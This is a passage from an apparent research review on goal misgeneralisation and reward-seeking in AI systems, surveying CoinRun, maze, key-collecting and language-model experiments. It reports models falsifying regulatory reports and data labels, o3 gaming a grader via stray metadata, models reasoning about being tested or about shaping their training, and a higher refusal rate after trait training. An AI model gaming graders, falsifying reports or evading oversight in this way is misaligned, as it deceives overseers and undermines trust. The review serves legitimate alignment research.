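The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar pattern in a second evaluation, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

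These results are evidence against a pure proxy-seeker, at least on these tasks. A model that aimed only to pass tests would have no reason to change its quotation marks after learning a grader's preferences. Simple habits like grabbing rubbish are also a poor explanation, since the documents changed the model's beliefs about the grader and its behaviour changed to match. But "do what the grader likes" could itself be a habit that coding tasks trigger. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, so their findings are compatible with a model that takes graders into account when it writes code and users when it chats. A similar gap in tasks very unlike its training would be better evidence of a general reward-seeker.

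The method does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both in their definition. It also doesn't show that the model is running a search, because a model could act on its beliefs about the grader by following a rule, without comparing plans. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from inside another model. Anthropic found that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This shows that the representation is part of the cause of the behaviour, but not what the model ultimately values.

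Fine-tuning also made both versions of the early checkpoint break their promises less often than the original, probably because the documents made honesty more salient in general. In some coding environments the models rarely recalled the new facts. The researchers also could not rule out that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favoured one authority.

The method did respond as expected to known reward hackers. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, and its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The effect was far smaller in a second hacker, based on the model Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues note that this matches Redwood's view that this model had internalised hacking less strongly.

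### How far the finding extends

A model's motive can be hard to infer from its written reasoning, even though the reasoning sometimes makes it look obvious. When a user asked for a random odd number, a late o3 checkpoint noticed stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities training, reasoning about oversight had become so elaborate in some scenarios that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. People who first saw this reasoning often concluded that o3 merely sought reward on the current episode. One researcher who had examined it replied that "we can't tell what it is", since a model protecting some other goal might reason the same way.

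It is also unclear how much of this survives safety training. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than two checkpoints from the capabilities run. A commenter tentatively inferred that capabilities training creates a drive towards reward, which safety training can undo or at least mask. Good behaviour in a released model can't show whether the drive was undone or only masked. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of test runs, against 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also mentioned in 41–51% of samples that it might be in a test. For this reason, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

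Evidence for the instrumental motive would differ, because a schemer has to care about what training does to it. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that another language model, GLM-5.3, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour. A model that cared only about its current reward would have little reason to consider this. Such reasoning fits a schemer or an influence-seeker better, although it doesn't show that the model acts to control the effects of training.

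The o3 result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to favour reward-seeking, as the toy model would suggest. Differences in ability or fine-tuning could also explain the failure. For now, the evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes mainly from one run of one model.

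Comparing checkpoints shows that a trait has become more common, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified it empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines. They intend such measurements to provide common ground for testing the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread, including those above about speed, simplicity and variety. The remedy depends on the cause. Better graders should help if flawed graders caused the rise in o3, but they might not help on their own if varied tasks caused it, because a model that correctly predicts a perfect grader still earns full marks.

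## Experiments in which agents pursued a proxy

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrated proxy alignment with hypothetical cleaning robots, and Hubinger soon asked for real examples. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) suggests training an agent in an environment where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives lead to different behaviour. Researchers would look for an agent that competently pursues a proxy while earning little of the true reward.

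In a fuller proposal soon afterwards, Hubinger described an agent that learns to get out of small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The test is a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, find the exit, or find its way competently to the arrow. (One reader could not tell from the pictures whether the exit or the arrow was supposed to be the goal.)

Hubinger also set two conditions. The environment had to be natural enough to contain proxies that nobody had put there on purpose, because he thought it would prove little to construct two rewards that are identical in training and then watch an agent follow the wrong one. The network also had to be able to learn to search. Few experiments since then have fully met either condition.

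In the same year, Barnett proposed an environment in which an agent moves around a maze containing keys and chests. Any key opens any chest, opening a chest uses up both, and the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. Chests are plentiful and keys are scarce in training, and the reverse is true in the test. Barnett hoped that the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible and would keep doing so in the test, when most of them were useless. A participant in the discussion liked the idea but warned that a key-collecting agent might follow too simple a policy to count as a mesa-optimiser.

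### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations in 2022. Most of them use Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically, so that an agent cannot do well by memorising a few of them. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps using proximal policy optimisation, which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate how much reward is still to come. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. Once training stops, only the actor affects what the agent does.

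In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

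An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers measured how often this happened when the coin was invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, which suggests that it still attracted them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no such attraction, as their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, so the pursuit of the proxy does not depend on one particular set-up.

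Hubinger wanted experiments with a natural proxy, and CoinRun comes closer to that than most of these experiments. The coin is at the right-hand end in the original game, so the researchers had to change only the test levels.

### Whether the agent seeks the wall

In ordinary levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour fits both "move right" and "move to the end wall". Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right.

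Although the reward was for the coin, the actor learned to go right and the critic learned to value being next to the wall at the end of the level. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent went through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall and fell afterwards.

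This is possible because the actor learns from the critic only in situations that occur in training. The agent cannot walk through the wall during training, so an actor that always moves right ends up where the critic's estimates are highest. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two parts have different inductive biases. They add that an actor could pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

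Inferring the agent's objective from its critic would have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour at the permeable wall. The result is also evidence that the actor was not planning towards the situations its critic rated highest, because such an actor would have stopped at the wall or turned back. The actor could have been searching with some other objective, but nothing in the experiment suggests this, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Their networks had no memory and saw a single frame at a time, which makes search less likely according to the 2019 account.

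### Cheese, gems and lines

Langosco and colleagues created their next proxy deliberately, using Procgen's maze game, in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese that is normally in a random place. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they then moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later ran a similar experiment and also calculated what its agents would have earned if the reward had been for reaching the corner. The agents kept enough of their ability in the new mazes to pursue that goal.

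In a further version, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so its position could not help the agent. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, as mentioned earlier. That figure comes from 102 trials and leaves out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward is equally consistent with "yellow things" and "lines", so whether the choice is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation only on the assumption that the agent was meant to collect lines.

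Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the agent really preferred colour to shape. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with redrawn objects, which also cut a training run from about 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes and let them train over 1,000 agents.

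With the original pair of objects, most of 100 agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the line was green, many preferred it, while others still went for the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red grid and the green one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either grid. A green line looks like the goal to an agent that uses the green grid, but the yellow gem is the better match for an agent that uses the red one. When agents chose between a red line and a green one on black backgrounds, they divided roughly evenly. Their choice explained about 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, a substantial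 part but less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected.

So people described the agent as liking yellow, but its rule did not involve yellow as such. The rule also varied between agents that did equally well in training. In a further set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Brown and Young used one seed per agent in their mazes, so chance may explain some of the individual agents' preferences, but it is less likely to explain patterns across all 108. All these experiments studied behaviour, and the researchers chose which features would coincide in each.

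### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues also built Barnett's environment, with twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In CoinRun, running to the end always earned the reward. A key earns nothing by itself, and it can lead to a reward only if there is a chest left to open. If an agent picks up $k$ keys and has reached $c$ different chests by the end, it can have opened at most

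$$\text{chests opened} \le \min(k, c)$$

In a training maze with 3 keys and 6 chests, the agent can open at most 3 chests, and one fewer for every key it leaves behind. Chests are so common that it will usually come across one on the way to the next key, so the task is almost entirely collecting keys. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, the agent can still open at most 3 chests, but three of the keys are worthless and it should look for chests instead.

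The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The detour earned no extra reward, and it slightly reduced the agent's total because later rewards count for less. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this objective because it encounters keys more often than rewards.

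The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these displayed keys, leaving chests unopened. It seems to have learned to approach anything that looks like a key, but little about what keys are for. That fits a set of visual habits better than a search through plans, though a planner with a poor model of the game might make the same mistake. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-coded ones, one that collects keys perfectly and one that opens chests perfectly. Langosco and colleagues report no such comparison, so their evidence here is more descriptive than for CoinRun.

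They call key collection an instrumental goal because keys are a means of opening chests, but under the 2019 classification it is the side-effect form. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* also calls for an example of the instrumental form, and none of these small agents is a clear one.

### The examples of Shah and colleagues

Shah and colleagues collected cases from a wider range of systems. For each case, they required the model to remain visibly capable in the new setting and to do nearly as well as possible at some other, non-trivial task. To count as capable of a task, a model must adapt to it quickly, for instance with a little extra training, compared with learning it from scratch. Their definition, which they offer as provisional, excludes a model that fails only because the intended task has become too hard.

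Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but each destroy one monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and there were almost always monsters around for that long, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The agent had thus caused the distribution shift itself. Its objective seemed to lie somewhere between the intended one and a pure preference for shields. The training data contained enough information to distinguish the two, since apples had earned points and shields never had, but an agent with the wrong preference also did well in short episodes.

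An agent that chops trees had a similar problem while learning continuously in one environment, with no separate test. The chance of a new tree appearing at each step rose with the number standing, from one in a million with none to about 9% with one and about 29% with nine. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both fitted its experience. Once it became competent, it felled nearly every tree, received almost no reward for a long time, and only then learned to leave some standing. This could equally be described as unfinished learning, but when Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and further learning could no longer help.

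In their language model example, the model learned the task from its prompt, without reinforcement learning or other training in the usual sense. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten written examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as $j + o - 6$. In each example, the model asks the user for the unknown values before answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given $6 + 2$, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The prompt had told it to give the answer when all the values were known, but every example also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first".

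The most convincing of these cases involves a proxy that nobody designed. Shah and colleagues tested an agent, built by other researchers, that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent earned rewards only for its own visits, although training also included a separate task of predicting the bot's position. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties and scoring far worse than if it had moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

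The sphere agent could observe its own past reward, so in principle it could have noticed the penalties, left the bot and explored, but it kept following the bot. Hubinger had suggested a similar experiment in 2019, in which an agent observes its reward and the experimenter then changes that reward, to test whether the agent refers to the signal or has fixed its goal in training.

Shah and colleagues are less sure about InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. Its training may have contained few harmful requests, so the goal "be informative" would have fitted the training data as well as "be informative when it is harmless". However, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. If the raters would have preferred the harmful answer, the reward was at fault, and the answer is not evidence that the model pursued a proxy.

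None of these examples shows an internal search. Their definition is broad enough to include image classifiers, such as one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. The only example that certainly searches for the best option by an explicit objective is a toy flight-booking assistant, whose designers wrote the search themselves. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of cost, stops and whether it flies at night, then picks the flight with the highest score. Training finds weights that reproduce Alice's past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce those choices. The table shows one of her two past choices and a new choice invented for illustration.

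| Flight | Alice's true rating | Learned rating |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: non-stop, night, cost 7 (Alice took this) | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: non-stop, day, cost 3 | −3 | 3 |
| New choice: non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

Alice hates flights with stops so much that her past choices reveal little about her other preferences. The assistant has inferred that she likes expensive night flights, and it searches for them efficiently.

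Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The same is true of the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. They show that an agent trained with a correct reward can competently pursue the wrong goal, and the sphere agent shows that this can happen without anyone designing it to.

### Language models that learned to choose A

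Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school maths problems into questions with four options and trained models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning. The correct answer was always option A. The reward was right every time, whereas in many well-known cases of cheating by language models the grader rewarded the cheating, so those cases do not count here. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct option in a random position. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same training questions with the options shuffled.

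Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose A on 99% of the test questions and got 26% right, about what a model that always chose A would get. The copy trained on shuffled options chose A on 33% and got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B got 82% right when trained on shuffled options and 31% when trained without shuffling. The largest Qwen2.5 models mostly did not default to A, and their accuracy stayed high. Size does not fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B is larger than one of the Qwen models that stayed accurate.

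The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, so Mishra and colleagues could check whether the models had forgotten how to do the maths. The models often still worked out the right number but then chose an option that did not match it, usually A. The table gives the share of all test questions on which this happened, measured once by an automatic check of the last number in the reasoning and once by another language model's judgement.

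| Model | Number check: shuffled training | Number check: always A | Model judge: shuffled training | Model judge: always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

The two measures differ widely for the 3B model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both measures rise sharply in the models that learned the shortcut.

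The habit also spread to general-knowledge questions. Across 50 of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, up from 27%. Mishra and colleagues then gave the model a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and in none when they moved it to B. This was a single prompt, but the swap rules out a preference for the harmful text. In two of the three runs, the model still chose A for about 84% of the general-knowledge questions after 200 further training steps with shuffled options.

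This is the strongest recent evidence in language models that a correct reward can teach a correlated rule, because reinforcement learning produced the rule and the comparison copies exclude most other causes. It is a weaker example of a goal, because choosing A takes no skill and so hardly meets Shah and colleagues' requirement for a non-trivial task. Choosing A also requires no search, and the written reasoning suggests that the rule overrides whatever deliberation the model does. The proxy was also as easy to learn as the researchers could make it. They built in a perfect correlation, and in the first stage of training the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

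### Planted policies and earlier training

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained two policies into Gemma 3 1B, a small model. They fine-tuned it to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B. "Bob" does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

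They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers to questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On the same questions with label B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because the model now acted as Alice all the time. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

Their simplified model of this process treats the language model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies. If policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training tasks, gradient ascent changes the logit $\eta_i$ that sets its weight at the rate

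$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that do better than average gain weight and the others lose it. What a policy does outside the training tasks does not appear anywhere in the equation. If several policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts with the most weight grows fastest. A proxy that a model is already inclined to follow would therefore have an advantage over an equally good objective that it rarely considers.

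In one variation, the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. A model has to know the right answer to be wrong in this way every time, so this behaviour shows more clearly than a refusal that its ability is intact. The researchers observed the same qualitative pattern in this variation and when the two sets of tasks were real collections of different questions. In another version, the tasks carried dates. Training on 2025 tasks improved performance on those tasks, but the model still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve performance on 2027 tasks.

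Barzdukas and colleagues describe their construction as artificial. Training only selected between characters the researchers had already put in the model, so it did not create a proxy. The experiment also gives no evidence of search, because each character follows a fixed rule. It does show that a correct reward can remove good behaviour a model already had, if that behaviour is tied to a policy that scores badly in training.

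Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from data that fit several values. Researchers at Anthropic trained two models on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses. One model's documents attributed the preference to affordability, and the other's to pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of cheese preferences, and each generalised towards the value in its own documents. The experiment used examples instead of a reward, and the researchers supplied both values, so it does not show whether a proxy would arise on its own.

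In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025), the researchers had a language model write solutions under one prompt, then trained it on them under another, with every outcome correctly labelled. According to Azarbal's summary, this could still increase the model's tendency to hack rewards, even when the training and test problems came from the same distribution. The reasoning in the training data offers a partial explanation. Half of it mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. Training on a correct solution may also strengthen a focus on passing the tests if the reasoning behind the solution had that focus. But most of the reasoning looked innocent, and the researchers introduced the change of prompt themselves. The evidence is again behavioural, although the written reasoning gives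 some indication of what the model was aiming at.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language model agent in grids where a key had no use, in one case because the researchers had removed the door. The agent handled useful keys reliably, but useless ones also influenced its behaviour. The researchers conjecture that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its proxy would resemble the chest-opening agent's, except that nobody set up the training to produce it. But the researchers did not train the model or test the conjecture, and the agent's task came from its prompt, so the experiment cannot show that a training reward produced the attraction to keys.

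## Varied training environments

The CoinRun agents trained on levels with widely varied layouts, but the coin never moved, so running right earned the same reward as fetching it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that this kind of variety is not enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation, and that agents need "diversity of a different sort".

A training level separates two objectives only if pursuing one earns less there than pursuing the other. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the training levels are distinguishing environments in this sense, and that pursuing the proxy loses an average of $\Delta$ points in each of them. Averaged over all levels, the proxy's disadvantage is

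$$J_{\text{goal}} - J_{\text{proxy}} = \varepsilon\,\Delta$$

More levels with the coin at the end leave $\varepsilon$ at zero, however different they look.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place during training. They tested how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran on to the end of the level, and used the miss rate for an invisible coin as the baseline. They also recorded how often agents died or got stuck, to avoid confusing a loss of skill with a wrong goal.

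The miss rate started somewhat below this baseline and fell sharply once just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. More randomisation reduced it further.

The incentive behind this change was small. A coin is worth 10 points, so an agent that ignores it in 2% of levels loses at most 0.2 points per level on average, and less if it sometimes hits the coin by accident. But the randomised levels probably made up more than 2% of the agent's early experience. Collecting the coin ends a level, so an agent that has run past it stays in the level, unrewarded, until it dies or runs out of time.

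The maze results were less encouraging. During training, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and they varied the region's size from 1 to 16. They then tested the agents in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Agents did better in the test as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner itself was no longer a reliable guide to the cheese.

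Moving the coin in one level in 50 was enough to change an agent's goal, but moving the cheese in nearly every maze often was not. This is probably because the coin agents trained on some levels of the same kind as the test levels, whereas the maze agents never saw cheese outside the top-right region. A maze agent could therefore learn to go to that region and then look for the cheese. The table shows how this policy would score in an invented maze with 200 squares, 16 of them in the region, if we ignore cheese found by accident on the way.

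| Policy | Training: cheese always in the corner | Training: cheese anywhere in the region | Training: cheese in the corner, but anywhere in 2% of mazes | Test: cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner square | 100% | 6% | 98.0% | 0.5% |
| Go to the region, then look for cheese | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 8% |
| Go to the cheese | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Randomising the cheese's position within the region rules out the crudest proxy, but a slightly better one still gets a perfect training score. Randomising it over the whole maze in 2% of cases puts both proxies at only a slight disadvantage. The table also suggests that the improvement with larger regions may not come from any change in what the policy aims at. If the region covered half the maze, the second policy would find the cheese in half of the test mazes with the same aim as before.

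This explanation is uncertain because the two games differ in other ways, such as how easily a network can pick out a coin or a piece of cheese. A closer comparison would place the cheese randomly in 2% of the training mazes. The coin result is also weaker evidence of generalisation than it may seem, because those agents trained on some levels like the test levels, unlike the agents in the researchers' other experiments. The result shows that a small amount of suitable data can be enough if developers know what to include.

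The timing of the variation may also matter. The coin agents saw randomised levels during their ordinary training. The language model had already learned to choose option A when later training shuffled the options, and in two of three runs it mostly kept choosing A.

### Where the variety can come from

Robotics researchers often train agents with domain randomisation. The simulator picks new values for settings such as colour, lighting, friction and weight at the start of each episode, in the hope that the real world will seem like one more variation. This works against any proxy that depends on a setting the developers randomise. Random door colours, for example, would stop an agent from scoring well by approaching red things. But if the door is always in the corner, an agent that just goes to the corner still gets a perfect score, so someone has to think of varying the door's position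 too.

Randomising everything at once has a different weakness, because the combinations of settings that distinguish a proxy from the goal may be rare. Suppose a proxy fails only when three independent settings each take a value that has a 10% chance. Only one episode in 1,000 then distinguishes it from the goal. If the reward is 10 points per episode, pursuing the proxy lowers the average score by at most 0.01 points.

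Simulators are a very useful source of variety because they can compute the correct reward in every situation they generate. For example, the program always tracks the coin's position. However, a simulator can generate only what its designers built, and every training episode takes place inside it. An agent that behaved well only in surroundings that looked simulated would therefore get a perfect training score, however much those surroundings varied.

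Developers can also train a network on recordings to predict what an agent will see next and what reward it will get, and then train the agent inside those predictions. Such a learned world model can produce situations that nobody programmed. But its information about rewards still comes from the recordings, and if every recorded coin is next to the end wall, the recordings don't show how much reward a coin earns elsewhere. The CoinRun agent's critic was trained on levels like these and learned to assign high value to the end wall instead of the coin. A reward predictor could make the same mistake, and an agent trained with it could learn to seek the wall even in imagined levels where the coin had moved.

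### More search and fewer proxies

Variety also favours learned search, as in the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, and builds the robust abilities that an agent needs to pursue any goal, right or wrong, in a new level. This can work against the first effect. Varying the layout of CoinRun's levels made the agent more capable without correcting its goal. An agent trained on only one level would arguably have been safer, though useless, because it would have got stuck in all the others.

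Developers cannot easily use variety to rule out proxies without also making the agent more capable. Moving the cheese around a maze separates reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, but it also gives the agent more routes to work out. The extra ability is welcome if the agent ends up with the right objective. The harder case is a proxy that holds across nearly all tasks, such as acquiring resources or seeking the reward itself, because variety rules out other proxies while strengthening the abilities the agent uses to pursue this one.

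The coin and cheese sweeps measured where agents went but not how they chose their routes, so they cannot show how the two effects compare. The Sokoban network learned to plan after training on varied levels, but that alone does not show that the variety caused the planning.

### Feedback from a language model

Sometimes developers cannot change the training environment, or cannot compute the reward in a changed one. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to supply the missing information through the reward instead. They used the same cheese maze, with regions of up to size 10, and GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model. The procedure was as follows:

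1. They trained an agent on the ordinary reward for two thirds of its 75 million steps.
2. They gave GPT-4 text versions of the agent's paths and asked how its training might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.
3. They ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, without training it there, and had GPT-4 choose the better path in each of 1,800 pairs.
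4. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it as the reward for the rest of the agent's training, back in the original mazes.

If $R(\omega)$ is the total reward the model assigns to a path $\omega$, the model is fitted so that

$$P(\omega_1 \text{ preferred to } \omega_2) = \frac{e^{R(\omega_1)}}{e^{R(\omega_1)} + e^{R(\omega_2)}}$$

matches GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever path came second, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

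At seven region sizes, agents trained this way did better in the test than agents trained only on the ordinary reward, and at three they did equally well. The gain was largest at size 4 and shrank for large regions, where ordinary training already taught a goal that generalised fairly well. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese never moved. The unidentifiability argument predicts this, since even a perfect reward model cannot distinguish between two agents that take the same paths.

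Nait El Barj and Sautory see promise for supervising systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, but it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases. Half of the paths did, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers had also told GPT-4 that the cheese was the goal. GPT-4 contributed a useful guess about what might go wrong, but a developer could have used that guess more directly by moving the cheese in training. A better language model would make fewer errors in judging paths, but it would not help at size 1.

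### Training language models on beneficial traits

Developers cannot list every situation a language model will meet, so they need good behaviour to carry over from the situations they train on. Earlier research had found that bad behaviour carries over. Models trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful advice and deceive people. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether good behaviour also carries over.

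The OpenAI researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They had a language model write realistic conversations that test each trait in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the answers. The conversations involve competing interests, uncertain facts or pressure from the user. In one, a student has lost the data from a lab experiment and has 45 minutes to hand in the report. The model trained on these traits advised handing in an honest but incomplete report, while the comparison model offered typical values labelled as illustrative. Situations like these can act as distinguishing environments, because pleasing the user and being truthful lead to different answers.

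These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data. A baseline model was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on standard data. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average and the baseline scored 0.406. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of deception, reward hacking, health advice and other behaviour, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher than the baseline.

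Two further models were trained to test whether this improvement came from overlap between training and test subjects. One was trained on trait conversations that excluded health and science, and it still improved on health evaluations. The other was trained only on health conversations, and it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, it scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking, against 0.136 for the baseline.

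| Trait conversations | Behaviour rewarded | Evaluations | Significantly better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve domains | Beneficial traits | 53 | 30 |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | 19 | 14 |
| Twelve domains | Beneficial traits | 10 | 7 |
| Twelve domains | General helpfulness | The same 10 | 0 |

The last two rows compare models that saw the same conversations and differed only in the reward for them. Varied situations had no measurable benefit when the reward did not favour the intended behaviour, and in the cheese maze a better reward had no benefit when the situations did not vary. Training apparently needs both situations where the proxy and the goal call for different behaviour and a reward that favours the intended behaviour in those situations. The success of the health-only model also suggests that the conflicts within each conversation matter more than a wide range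 of subjects, although the researchers did not test this directly.

Variety in safety training may also limit the damage from a flawed reward. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that reward hacking in coding environments led to broad misbehaviour. They also found three remedies that worked, one of which was diverse safety training using human feedback. The others were to prevent the hacking and to use inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the misbehaviour in the training prompt so that the model is less likely to show it without being asked.

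Jagadeesh and colleagues considered whether their model had simply become more cautious. It refused in 23.9% of evaluation samples, against 13.2% for the baseline, and in 2.7% of everyday chats, against 1.5%. But when they compared only questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It might also have learned to recognise tests. On 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, which should look less like tests, it did better on 14, though by an average of only 3.6 points.

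The new behaviour was fairly robust. A prompt that told the models to give bad medical advice lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. The trait-trained model also held up better after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that experiment had no reinforcement learning, so the standard part of the training could account for the difference.

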